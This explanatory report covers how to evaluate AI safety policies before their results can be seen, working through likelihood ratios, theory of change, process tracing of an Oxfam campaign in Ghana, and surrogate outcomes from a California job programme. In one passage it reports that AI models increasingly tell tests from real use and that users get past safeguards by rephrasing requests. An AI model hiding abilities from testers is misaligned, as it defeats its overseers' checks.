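# Evaluating AI governance interventions before their outcomes can be observed

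## Why AI policies must be judged before their results are known

Evaluating an AI governance intervention means finding out whether it has its intended effect. An intervention is a law, company policy, agreement or programme adopted to change what happens, such as a statute that obliges AI companies to report dangerous incidents or a company's promise to test its models before releasing them. Governments have evaluated schools, job programmes and medicines for decades, and most of their methods involve waiting for the results and comparing them with results elsewhere. Waiting and comparing are both difficult for AI safety policies.

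The harms that worry policymakers most are rare or have yet to occur. One is an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped an amateur build. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. A policy that completely prevents such events can leave no observable evidence that it worked. Policymakers still have to decide whether to keep, extend or drop the policy, usually long before they could know whether it works.

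Rapid progress in AI makes it harder to judge policies by their results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, the proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models, which can write, translate and program. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators had to draft a new chapter. Even a rule that arrives in time can become less effective. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when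 it answers, which a threshold on training does not count. Similarly, by the time an evaluator finishes a careful three-year study, the models it covers may no longer be in use.

### Quiet years as evidence

The most natural defence of a safety policy, that nothing terrible has happened since it began, is weak evidence that the policy works. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without an effective policy and 0.5% with one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 95% (0.99⁵) if the policy does nothing and about 98% (0.995⁵) if it works.

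Statisticians compare two such figures with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is about 1.03, so someone who first gave the policy a 50% chance of working should now give it 50.6%. Reaching a ratio of 3, which is still modest evidence, would take nearly 220 years without a catastrophe.

A catastrophe would also be limited evidence that a policy had failed, because one could still happen under a policy that halves the risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is about 4.9% if the policy does nothing and 2.5% if it works, so a catastrophe is only about twice as likely under a useless policy as under a good one. An observer who initially gave the policy an even chance of working would lower that to about one in three after a catastrophe.

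The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, which overstates the evidence from quiet years. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. If so, no loss of control could have occurred in earlier years under any policy, so the likelihood ratio for those years is almost exactly 1.

None of this applies to harms that happen often. If a policy halves a kind of fraud that occurs 200 times a year (again an illustrative figure), one year's count should be enough to show the drop. The obstacle for these harms is poor record-keeping. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic data on how common and how serious these harms are.

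### The missing comparison

Even if a well-counted harm clearly fell after a policy took effect, the policy might not be the cause. The harm might have fallen anyway, because the police got better or criminals moved on to something else. Saying that a policy "worked" means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators look for something they can observe to stand in for it.

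The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), a supplement to the Treasury's evaluation manual, the Magenta Book, sets out the standard methods for evaluating impact. It is mostly about the government's own use of AI rather than AI governance. Its four worked examples are hypothetical: a system that checks grant applications, a tool that summarises documents for civil servants, a chatbot on a government website and a system that helps decide which patients with a chronic disease get support first. But because the methods are standard, it is useful to ask which of them would also work for a law on catastrophic risk.

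Experiments rank first among evaluation methods. An evaluator randomly assigns people to a group that gets the intervention or one that does not, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else. This is easy with a digital tool, because the evaluator can randomise who has access, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. A legislature cannot do the same with a safety law that binds a handful of companies, and the harm from a catastrophe in the control group would spread beyond that group.

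When randomising is impossible, the guidance suggests quasi-experiments, which use statistics to build a comparison group after the fact. Difference-in-differences, for example, compares the change over time in a group that has the policy with the change in a group that lacks it. Using it to compare California with a state that has no AI safety law would be difficult because companies sell the same models in both. A developer that adds a safeguard to comply with one state's law may well keep it for everyone, and the comparison would then show no difference because the law had worked in both states.

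That leaves theory-based methods, in which the evaluator writes down how the intervention should bring about its result, then gathers evidence from many sources on whether events followed that path. The UK government recommends these methods for interventions in complex systems or with uncertain results, but warns that they do not aim to give a precise figure for the effect. One such method is contribution analysis, which asks how far an intervention contributed to a result alongside other causes. Process tracing is another way to work without a comparison group. It tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence each rival explanation should have left.

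### The theory of change

All theory-based evaluation starts from a theory of change, which is a written account of the steps by which people expect an intervention to produce its result, and the assumptions behind them. The idea owes much to the American evaluation scholar Carol Weiss. In the early 1990s she sat on a committee of the Aspen Institute, a US think tank, that was studying how to evaluate neighbourhood programmes for children and families. These programmes were hard to evaluate because a single one might combine family centres, pooled budgets and efforts to get neighbours to know each other, and any benefit to the children would come years later.

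In her 1995 chapter for the committee, *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss traced the lineage of these programmes back through the War on Poverty of the 1960s. According to the Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins*, she argued that such programmes are hard to evaluate largely because their founders never spell out the assumptions behind them. People knew which activities they wanted to fund and which distant goal they hoped to reach, but had only a vague idea of the steps between. Learning for Sustainability writes in *Using a theory of change (ToC) to better understand your program* that the "mini-steps" that must come first therefore get little attention, although they are all that anyone can check in the early years.

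The remedy is to work backwards from the long-term goal. *An Introduction to Theory of Change*, from the Global Family Research Project, describes five steps: stating the goal, mapping back to the conditions that must hold before it can come about, choosing actions that would create those conditions, picking an indicator for each condition, and writing it all out as a narrative.

A simple, imaginary law might require every frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test each new model before release for whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the answer is yes or unclear, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. The law aims to reduce biological attacks by preventing would-be attackers from getting useful help from AI. This requires effective safeguards on every model capable of helping, so developers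 must run tests that identify those models.

Evaluators sort the results along such a chain into outputs, outcomes and impact. Outputs are what the intervention directly produces, outcomes are the changes in behaviour that follow, and impact is the change in the problem the intervention is meant to address.

| | In the example | What one could measure | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
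| Output | Developers test new models and file reports | Share of new models with a report before release | The tests miss the dangerous ability |
| Outcome | Developers add safeguards to risky models or hold them back | Share of risky models with safeguards; hours that outside testers need to get past them | Determined users get past the safeguards |
| Impact | Fewer biological attacks | Almost nothing for years | Attackers switch to a model without safeguards |

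Most of what an evaluator can learn early comes from the last column, because each assumption can be examined without waiting for an attack. In this example, all of them look doubtful. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. And some developers release open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall these models, and their safeguards are easier to remove.

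The middle row raises the counterfactual again. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The imaginary law is meant to produce exactly this behaviour, but the companies acted under their own policies. If the law had taken effect that January, its supporters could have credited it with the new safeguards, and they would have been wrong, or at least unable to show they were right.

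### Measuring near the policy or near the problem

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, sorts measures of regulatory performance into three levels. The first covers the regulator's inputs and activities, such as the staff it deploys and the rules it adopts. The second covers the behaviour of the regulated companies, especially whether they comply. The third covers changes in the underlying problem, which he calls "outcomes" and which are labelled "impact" in the table above. He holds that the best indicators will almost always be those that measure the problem the regulation was supposed to solve. His reasoning is hard to fault, since an agency can issue many rules, and companies can obey all of them, without the problem being solved if the rules address the wrong thing.

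Most measures of AI governance track what governments do, rather than whether people are safer as a result. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how states make AI policy, cites figures showing that the number of US state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. It also cites a review in which public records confirmed the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements, though some of the others may have been implemented without leaving a public record.

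For rare harms, nobody can act on Coglianese's preference in time. The practical substitute is a leading indicator, an early measure that people expect to change before the final result does. Within weeks of a new seat belt law, officials can count how many drivers wear belts, and the count is a fair guide to later deaths because crash research has linked belts to survival. No such research yet supports an AI indicator such as the hours it takes to break a safeguard. Its value depends on the theory of change, and if a later assumption in that theory fails, the indicator can improve for years without affecting the risk. Medical researchers have had the same problem with surrogate outcomes, the early measures they use in place of the final result.

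Evaluators may also be tempted to choose an indicator because it is easy to count. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found a clear example in a related field when it reviewed claims that AI makes the public sector more productive. Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that most of the studies looked at savings of time or money but not at whether services got better or fairer, and that few followed the use of AI over time. The institute warned that a single estimate of this kind can contribute to decisions to spend billions.

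Nobody can observe what a policy does for people while officials are still writing it, so Gaikwad and colleagues ask whether it would allow an affected person to learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and have it corrected. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and read 49 governance documents from 19 states. In North Carolina, the duties that let the state keep track of its own AI systems were already in force. Agencies had a duty to notify people, but people had no right to demand notice, and the provisions on challenge and correction were only advisory. This evidence is available before any harm occurs, but it concerns only a policy's design, and a right on paper may not be used. They worry that an inventory and a public plan could build trust before anyone has a binding way to complain, and they name dated milestones for checking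 whether that is happening.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues concluded that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited", partly because too few people report and monitor incidents. Outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies were also scarce, and the new legal duties in Europe, South Korea and California were too recent to assess in detail. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others, which shows that a commitment is a poor indicator of what a company will do.

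Policymakers face what has been called the evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may entrench a policy that is ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed in the meantime. Different people bear these harms. Companies and users bear the burden of a bad rule from the day it takes effect, while the people harmed by the lack of a rule may not be identifiable until it is too late.

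*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) leans towards acting before harm appears. Drawing on the history of other industries, it argues for using evidence beyond observed harms and stresses the importance of the opportunity to make policy early. It cites pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as governance that supported both innovation and public trust. These are fair examples, but they are successes chosen with hindsight. People deciding at the time would have needed another way to tell a good rule from a bad one.

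Policy choices are seldom final, which makes the dilemma less severe. Officials can adopt a rule, watch its early effects and decide again, provided they settle beforehand what would make them continue or stop. The UK government advises evaluators to plan this way, using quick methods during the first roll-out and regular studies later, and to be open about what they can learn at each stage. It also advises them to record a baseline before the intervention begins, the one step they can't make up for later. If a legislature wants to know in 2029 whether its law led developers to test more, somebody has to record what testing they do now.

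## Tracing causes in one case: Oxfam's health campaign in Ghana

A baseline is useful only if it is accurate. In early 2011, Ghana's National Health Insurance Authority said that the public insurance scheme it ran covered 62% of the population. Apoya and Marriott estimated in *Achieving a Shared Goal* that the true figure could be as low as 18%. They wrote for a campaign by Ghanaian civil society groups and Oxfam, the international anti-poverty charity, to replace the scheme with tax-funded health care, free for everyone.

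The gap came mostly from the way the authority counted. As Oxfam (2011) explained in a reply to its critics, the official total included every registration since the scheme began. Someone who renewed a card was counted again, and people who had dropped out, emigrated or died stayed in the total. The campaigners had been asking for current membership data since September 2010, but the authority's senior managers would not release it, so the campaigners worked out the 18% from the authority's annual report.

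The authority replied within days that the campaigners' methods were seriously flawed and that this was typical of Oxfam. In the United States, the Center for Global Development's *Really Oxfam?* (2011) accused the charity of ignoring household surveys and impact evaluations. Oxfam then used a 2008 household survey to calculate that between 20.5% and 30% of people had been valid members that year, when the authority was claiming 61%. The campaigners were probably right that the official figure was far too high, but their own may have been somewhat too low.

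The government later changed its position. Sylvester Anemena, chief director of the Ministry of Health, told a ministerial conference in Geneva that the campaign's report was "very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures", according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. He said the scheme covered 34% of the population, not 67% as the government had thought.

Ghana had one insurance authority and one campaign, so evaluators could not have used randomisation or a convincing comparison group to test whether the campaign caused the revision. Stedman-Bryce (2013), in *Effectiveness Review*, evaluated the campaign for Oxfam using process tracing, which needs no comparison group. To Befani's knowledge, this was the first use of process tracing to evaluate development work (*Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, 2021). She and Stedman-Bryce later reworked the evaluation with explicit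 probabilities.

### Steps and rivals

An evaluator begins by breaking the causal claim into steps. Melanie Punton and Katharina Welle do this for the Ghana campaign, as a teaching example, in the Centre for Development Impact's guide *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015). In their simplified version, civil society groups campaign together for free health care, and the public learns what is wrong with the current system. People then demand free care, officials back it to win public support, and the government changes its policies.

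This closely resembles a theory of change but has to meet a stricter standard. Each step must be necessary, specify who does what, directly cause the next step, and be something an evaluator could observe. "Training will lead to new policies" would fail because it leaves out the steps in between.

The evaluator then lists other possible causes for each step. Ghanaian groups might have been campaigning together before this campaign started, or a different campaign might have brought them together. The authority might have been about to revise its figures anyway.

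Oxfam's reply gives a reason to take that last rival seriously. It quotes an independent review, published by the Ministry of Health, which had already pointed out that the official 2009 total was an accumulated figure and that the number of people with a valid card was probably lower. So the government had this criticism before the campaigners published theirs. It could have acted on the review without any campaign, or it could have ignored the problem until the campaign made it embarrassing. To tell these apart, an evaluator would want to know whether anyone at the authority was working on a new method before March 2011.

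### Four kinds of test

Pieces of evidence differ in how strongly they can support or weaken a claim. Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, sorted them into four tests, and Andrew Bennett later arranged these by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting a claim. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, set them out in a table that students of the method still learn from. The tests are easiest to define by two probabilities: the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and the chance of finding it if the claim is false.

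- **Straw in the wind:** the evidence is somewhat more likely if the claim is true, but would be unsurprising either way. It shifts confidence a little whether or not it turns up.
- **Hoop:** the evidence is almost certain if the claim is true, but also fairly likely if it is false. A claim that fails is in serious trouble, while one that passes has only survived.
- **Smoking gun:** the evidence is very unlikely if the claim is false, but far from certain if it is true. Finding it strongly confirms the claim, and failing to find it does limited damage.
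- **Doubly decisive:** the evidence is almost certain if the claim is true and very unlikely if it is false, so the result settles the matter either way. Such evidence is rare.

Participants in Befani's workshops mixed up the middle two tests often enough to convince her that the method needed formal probabilities. She writes that, for someone hoping to confirm a claim, a smoking gun is evidence they would "love to see" and a hoop test is evidence they would "hate not to see".

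The Ghana campaign provides examples of three of the four tests. Advocacy for free health care increased after the campaigners published their report, which is a straw in the wind, since other groups could have been responsible. The claim that the campaign taught Ghanaian groups to work together had to pass a hoop test, because it would have been hard to credit the campaign with joint advocacy that was already common. The claim passed, since there had been little joint advocacy beforehand.

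Punton and Welle treat the Geneva remark as the smoking gun. They consider it highly unlikely that the delegation would have said this if the report had made no difference, because the authority had publicly dismissed the report and officials rarely credit their critics.

The remark is good evidence, though perhaps weaker than they suggest. Anemena worked for the ministry, whereas the insurance authority had rejected the report, and Oxfam's reply mentions documented conflict between the two. An official in his position might have found it easy to praise a report that embarrassed the other agency. He was also speaking about monitoring to an international audience that included the campaign's coordinator, so he had little reason not to be gracious about civil society. The remark may still be true, but these circumstances raise the chance that he would have said something similar even if his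 government had been revising the figures anyway, and the higher that chance, the weaker the remark is as evidence.

### Updating with numbers

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between the strength of the evidence and the change in confidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4. The rule is:

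*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

This report used the likelihood ratio earlier to show that five years without a catastrophe prove little. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

*Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) gives numbers for a general case much like Ghana's. One organisation publishes a report, another later adopts a new strategy, and an evaluator wants to know whether the report influenced the strategy. "Organisation X influenced organisation Y" is too vague to test, so Befani narrows it to the claim that staff at Y used this particular report to write an internal document, which then shaped a particular section of the strategy.

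If that is true, she puts the chance of finding long passages of identical text in the report and the internal document at only 50%, since staff might well have put the ideas in their own words. If it is false, she puts the chance at 5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.05, or 10. An evaluator who starts with even odds and finds the copied text ends with odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

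The same rule applies when the text is not found. The chance of finding no copied text is 50% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false, a ratio of 0.53, so confidence falls from 50% to about 34%. The table applies the rule to her other examples, starting from 50% each time. The two probabilities in the last row come from a separate illustration of hers, which fits the definition of a doubly decisive test.

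| Evidence | Test | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two documents broadly agree | Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Long passages are identical | Smoking gun | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| X gave Y confidential drafts | Straw in the wind | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |
| (separate illustration) | Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

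In this table, the straw-in-the-wind evidence raises confidence more than passing the hoop test does, so the labels are only rough. Collier warned against taking them rigidly. In a 2019 addendum to his article, he credits Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs with using continuous scales in place of his yes-or-no categories.

An evaluator can also combine independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their ratios. Suppose the two documents broadly agree, which passes the hoop test, but share no copied text, so there is no smoking gun. The ratios are 1.9 and 0.53, which multiply to 1, so the evaluator's confidence returns to 50%.

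Failing to find evidence should lower confidence in a claim only to the extent that an evaluator could have found it. Suppose Y keeps its internal documents secret and an evaluator has a one-in-five chance of seeing the relevant one. The chance of finding copied text is then 10% if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. Finding it would still multiply the odds that the claim is true by 10, but not finding it would lower confidence only from 50% to about 48%. When an organisation withholds its records, an outsider therefore learns almost nothing from the absence of a smoking gun in the published ones. The campaigners in Ghana had this problem with the authority's membership data.

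### Who chooses the probabilities?

The obvious objection is that the numbers are made up. No one has data on hundreds of similar cases to show how often two organisations share text by chance, so the evaluator has to estimate, and a small change in an estimate can greatly change the result.

Suppose, for illustration, that an official would make a remark like the one in Geneva 20% of the time if the report really had prompted the revision, and 2% of the time if it had not. The ratio is 10, so someone who started at 50% should now be 91% confident that the report prompted the revision. A sceptic who also started at 50%, but thinks diplomacy and rivalry between agencies make the second figure 10%, gets a ratio of 2 and should be 67% confident. They disagree only because they differ on how likely the remark would have been if the report had not prompted the revision. Disagreements about US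 controls on AI chip exports also depend partly on how likely the same events would have been without the controls.

Befani expects evaluators to look harder for links to the organisation they are studying than for links to others, forget rival reports they once knew about, and take a friendly official's word too readily. All of these errors make the evidence seem less likely under a rival explanation than it is. Evaluators may also underestimate the chance of passing a hoop test if the claim is true, so that failing the test will not refute the claim. When a client would like a claim to be true, Befani advises more suspicion of low values for either probability than of high ones.

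Itad, a consultancy that evaluates development programmes, recommends in *Bayesian confidence updating* that evaluators set both probabilities before collecting any evidence, so that they cannot adjust them to suit what they find. This works only for evidence they can anticipate. Hardly anyone planning an evaluation in Ghana would have predicted that an official would thank the campaigners in Geneva, and according to the Centre for Development Impact guide, evaluators can devise some tests only after seeing the data.

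Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman have defended going back and forth between theory and evidence in this way. In their Bayesian view, a piece of evidence has the same force whether the researcher thought of the test before or after finding it. That seems logically right, but someone who already knows what the evidence turned out to be is a poor judge of how surprising it should have been. It would therefore help to get a second estimate from people who know the country and have no stake in the result.

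Evaluators can use established methods to collect such estimates from several people. In Cooke's method, the experts never confer, and an analyst combines their answers mathematically. In the Sheffield method, they discuss the question and agree on a joint judgement. The Delphi method allows a limited, controlled exchange. Befani thinks most evaluations can use a simpler method, in which people give a verbal judgement such as "highly confident" and an analyst converts it into a range.

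Using a range also shows how much the conclusion depends on a guess. If the chance of finding copied text when there was no influence is between 5% and 15%, the evaluator's final confidence is between 77% and 91%, so the claim is more likely than not across the whole range. That might be enough for someone deciding whether to fund another such report, but someone who needs to be 90% sure would have to look for more evidence.

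In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) give step-by-step guidelines for the full calculation, but they do not recommend it for every piece of evidence, since a single case can involve dozens of pieces and several rival explanations. The main benefit of doing the calculation for the few strongest pieces is that critics can point to the number they dispute. Some political scientists still think the method, as now practised, introduces more bias than it removes. In *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of their textbook, Humphreys and Jacobs offer another way to constrain the guesses, by applying the same updating to correlations across many cases and to clues within one, so researchers do not have to treat each case as if it were the only one.

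### Repeated evidence and forgotten rivals

Double counting is one of two further problems that remain even when every individual number is reasonable. Suppose five Ghanaian officials each tell an evaluator that the report mattered, and each statement alone deserves a ratio of 3 (an illustrative figure). Multiplying the five ratios gives 243, which raises an even chance to 99.6%. But if all five are repeating what they heard the chief director say in Geneva, the evaluator has only one piece of evidence and should stop at 75%. Befani recommends treating connected observations as a package and estimating the chance of the whole package under each explanation. This is sound advice, but the evaluator first has to find out that the officials' statements are connected.

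The other problem is that the list of rival explanations may be incomplete. "The claim is false" covers every other explanation, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose the evaluator finds copied text and rates it as a smoking gun, then learns that a third organisation had published a similar report that both X and Y had borrowed from. The chance of identical text without any influence from X might be 40% rather than 5%. The ratio would then drop from 10 to 1.25, and confidence from 91% to 56%. The evaluator could not have discovered the missing explanation from the calculation itself. Evaluators usually guard against this by asking opponents of the campaign for their explanation, looking as hard for evidence of the rivals as for the favoured claim, and never treating any result as certain.

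Rival explanations may also both be true. Collier's addendum draws on work by Sherry Zaks, who distinguishes explanations that exclude each other from those that can operate together. In Ghana, officials may have learned from the ministry's own review that the figure was wrong, while the campaign may have put pressure on them to correct it. An evaluator who set the campaign against the ministry would be asking people to choose between two causes that may both have been necessary.

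### From a changed count to better health

Even if the campaign certainly caused the revision, correcting the count does not by itself improve anyone's health care. The campaigners wanted free universal health care, but Ghana still had the insurance scheme in 2025. The argument over enrolment numbers also continued. Fact-Check Ghana's *Health insurance enrollment contradictions in claims by Mintah Akandoh and Ato Forson* points out that the finance minister told parliament in March 2025 that active membership was 18.4 million, while the health minister put enrolment at 15.65 million that July.

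The Geneva remark also doesn't support much of the campaign's wider theory. In the five steps above, change comes through public awareness and demand, but the remark is evidence of a shorter route, in which officials read an embarrassing report and corrected a figure. Punton and Welle advise that confidence in a causal chain can be no greater than confidence in its weakest link. It is usually lower. For example, if each of five steps has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about 33%.

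The campaign's goal was free care, and the evidence on whether free care improves health was discouraging. The Center for Global Development's *Is Free Care Good for Health?* (2014) reported a study in which removing fees in rural Ghana had no effect on people's health. Researchers had similarly found no effect on physical health when Oregon expanded public insurance. Families do save money when care is free, which may be reason enough to want it. But a campaign that promised better health would need separate evidence that free care improves it, and comparing people with and without free care is far more useful for this than process tracing.

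Process tracing, like other theory-based methods, doesn't show how large an effect was. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, from the British environment and development research institute IIED, makes this clear. A final probability of 91% means that the campaign very likely played a part in the revision, not that it was responsible for 91% of it. It also doesn't show whether the government would have made the same revision a year later without the campaign. Oxfam's *Process Tracing* (2013), the draft protocol for reviews like Stedman-Bryce's, asks evaluators to end by giving the campaign a "contribution score" for each outcome, which summarises a judgement and should not be read as a measurement.

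### Judging the advocates instead

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubt that evaluators should be judging single campaigns. They argue that politics is too unpredictable for one campaign's result to reveal much about its quality. Opponents adapt, allies lose elections, and a tactic that worked once may fail the next time because everyone has seen it. Luck matters too, so a poor campaign can win because a scandal broke in the right week, while a well-run one loses. They therefore advise funders to judge the advocates: how well an organisation reads a political situation, how quickly it changes course, and what standing it has with the people it needs to persuade. They also advise funders to expect many grants to achieve nothing visible and to judge all their grants together over time, as investors in start-ups do.

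This argument is persuasive for a foundation choosing whom to support. A funder looking at the Ghana campaign in the spring of 2011 would have seen a report under attack from the government and foreign experts, and could easily have dismissed the campaign. But skill is hard to recognise without knowing which past successes an organisation brought about, and finding that out requires tracing causes in individual cases. Oxfam's *Influencing Policy and Civic Space* (2018) pools such cases, comparing 24 of its reviews from 2011 to 2017 using qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions tend to accompany success.

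The argument is less useful to a government deciding whether to keep a particular law. A foundation can fund thirty groups and justify the total spending by a few successes, but a legislature usually has only one law on a subject and has to judge it on its own.

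## When early measures predict late results: a job programme and two heart drugs

Process tracing cannot estimate the size of a long-term effect early. For that, evaluators use a surrogate outcome, such as tumour size in place of survival, or test scores in place of adult earnings. Eighteen months of records from a Californian job programme would have been enough to estimate its effect on employment over nine years. But two heart drugs improved the early measure as doctors had hoped, while patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

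### Nine years from six quarters

California set up the GAIN programme (Greater Avenues for Independence) in the 1980s to help people on welfare find work, and the research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. In Riverside County, staff encouraged people to take any job they found, while other counties put more weight on training. Riverside's programme group had 4,405 people and its control group 1,040. Over the next nine years, the programme group's employment rate was on average 6.4 percentage points higher than the control group's, and its earnings were $249 a quarter higher.

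Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) used these records in *The Surrogate Index* to find out how much sooner an evaluator could have estimated Riverside's long-term results. They set those results aside and tried to predict them from the first few quarters of data.

The simplest forecast is that the effect so far will last. After six quarters, the programme group's employment rate had averaged 11.7 points above the control group's. That is almost double the nine-year figure, because the effect was large at first and then faded. Some people who run experiments for companies use this kind of forecast, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate". For GAIN, it would have needed more than 25 quarters of data to come close to the nine-year figure.

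The surrogate index instead learns from past data how early results relate to late ones. The method has three steps:

1. Find older records that contain both the early and the late results of the same people, and estimate how the early ones predict the late one. Athey and colleagues used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme. Their early measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each quarter, and they also allowed for people's backgrounds.
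2. Apply that prediction to everyone in the new trial, treated and untreated, using only their early measures and backgrounds.
3. Subtract the untreated group's average prediction from the treated group's.

In symbols, let Y be the late result, S the early measures and X a person's background. The surrogate index μ is the average late result among people in the past data who had a given set of early measures and a given background:

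*μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]*

In a randomised trial, the estimated effect is then:

*average of μ(S, X) among the treated − average of μ(S, X) among the untreated*

Suppose, for illustration, that the only early measure is whether someone has a job in the sixth quarter. In the past data, people with a job then worked for 60% of the nine years, and people without one worked for 20%. If 40% of the treated group and 28% of the untreated group have a job in the sixth quarter, the average predicted shares of the nine years worked are 36% and 31.2%, so the estimated effect is 4.8 percentage points. A linear model does the same with several early measures, multiplying the effect on each measure by that measure's weight in the past data and adding up the results.

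The table gives the estimates for Riverside in percentage points, with standard errors (the typical size of the error due to chance) in brackets. The actual nine-year effect was 6.4 (1.2).

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index's estimate of the nine-year effect | Effect that the early measures miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) | 5.2 (1.0) |
| 2 | 8.7 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.3) | 3.4 (0.9) |
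| 4 | 11.0 (1.1) | 4.7 (0.5) | 1.8 (0.9) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.8) |
| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) | −0.4 (0.6) |
| 24 | 8.5 (1.0) | 6.4 (0.9) | −0.5 (0.3) |

Six quarters of data gave an estimate within 0.3 points of the actual effect, and more data hardly changed it. The estimate was also more precise than the one from the nine-year experiment. Athey and colleagues put the reduction in the standard error at 35%, but the figures they tabulate (0.6 against 1.2) suggest it was closer to half. The estimate was more precise because much of what happens to people over nine years has nothing to do with a job programme, and the index leaves out this noise.

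But a badly wrong estimate can have a small standard error. The nine-year effect estimated from the index after two quarters was 3.3 points, with a standard error of 0.3. This was about ten standard errors below the actual effect, so an official who trusted it would have thought the programme about half as effective as it was. The standard error reflects only chance variation in who was sampled, and the estimate was wrong for a different reason.

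### Three assumptions

The method relies on three assumptions. The first is that, apart from the treatment, the treated and untreated groups do not differ in any way that matters once the evaluator has adjusted for known differences in their backgrounds. Random assignment satisfied this assumption in Riverside.

The treatment must also affect the late result only through the early measures. Statisticians call this surrogacy, or Prentice's criterion, which Ross Prentice proposed for medical trials in 1989. It holds if, among people with the same early measures and background, knowing who had the treatment doesn't help predict the late result. An evaluator who has data on the late result too can test this by checking whether the treatment still helps predict it after accounting for the early measures and background.

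The last column of the table shows the result of this test. Among people with the same first-quarter record, those in the programme later had an employment rate 5.2 percentage points higher, so the first-quarter record left most of the effect unexplained. Among people with the same record through the sixth quarter, the difference was only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

The remaining assumption, which Athey and colleagues call comparability, is that the old relationship still holds in the new group. The GAIN data failed their test of it. Among people with the same six-quarter record, later employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than in the other counties, a gap too large to be chance. The estimate was still close, possibly because the predictions were too high by a similar amount for everyone. In the formula, an error of that kind disappears when one group's average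 is subtracted from the other's. An error would have remained if early jobs had predicted later work more or less strongly in Riverside than elsewhere.

Athey and colleagues could run these tests only because nine years had passed. They prove that an evaluator cannot test the assumptions with the data available at the time of the decision. They also calculate how much the six-quarter data can establish when either assumption is dropped. Without the assumption that the early measures carry the whole effect, the nine-year effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without the assumption that the old relationship still holds, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. So nearly all the precision of the estimate, 6.1 points give or take 0.6, comes from the assumptions.

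Evidence for the assumptions therefore has to come from elsewhere. Evaluators can hold back an intermediate result and test whether the early measures predict it. For example, they could use the first six quarters to predict employment in the third year, and check that prediction before relying on the same method for the ninth year. They can also look at which early measures predicted long-term results in similar programmes. Opportunity Insights, a research group, hopes to build a public library of surrogate indices that matched the long-term results of past experiments.

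Early measures have also predicted late results outside job training. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to estimate an intervention's effect on a business's revenue over 18 months, then compared the estimates with the real figures once they were available. After the first month, the index's estimates could not be distinguished from the actual effect. Choosing whom to target from revenue over the first one to six months alone, without accounting for how it related to later revenue, did not detectably improve on what the business was already doing.

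### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack run a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too. In an editorial, Maloney (1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989.

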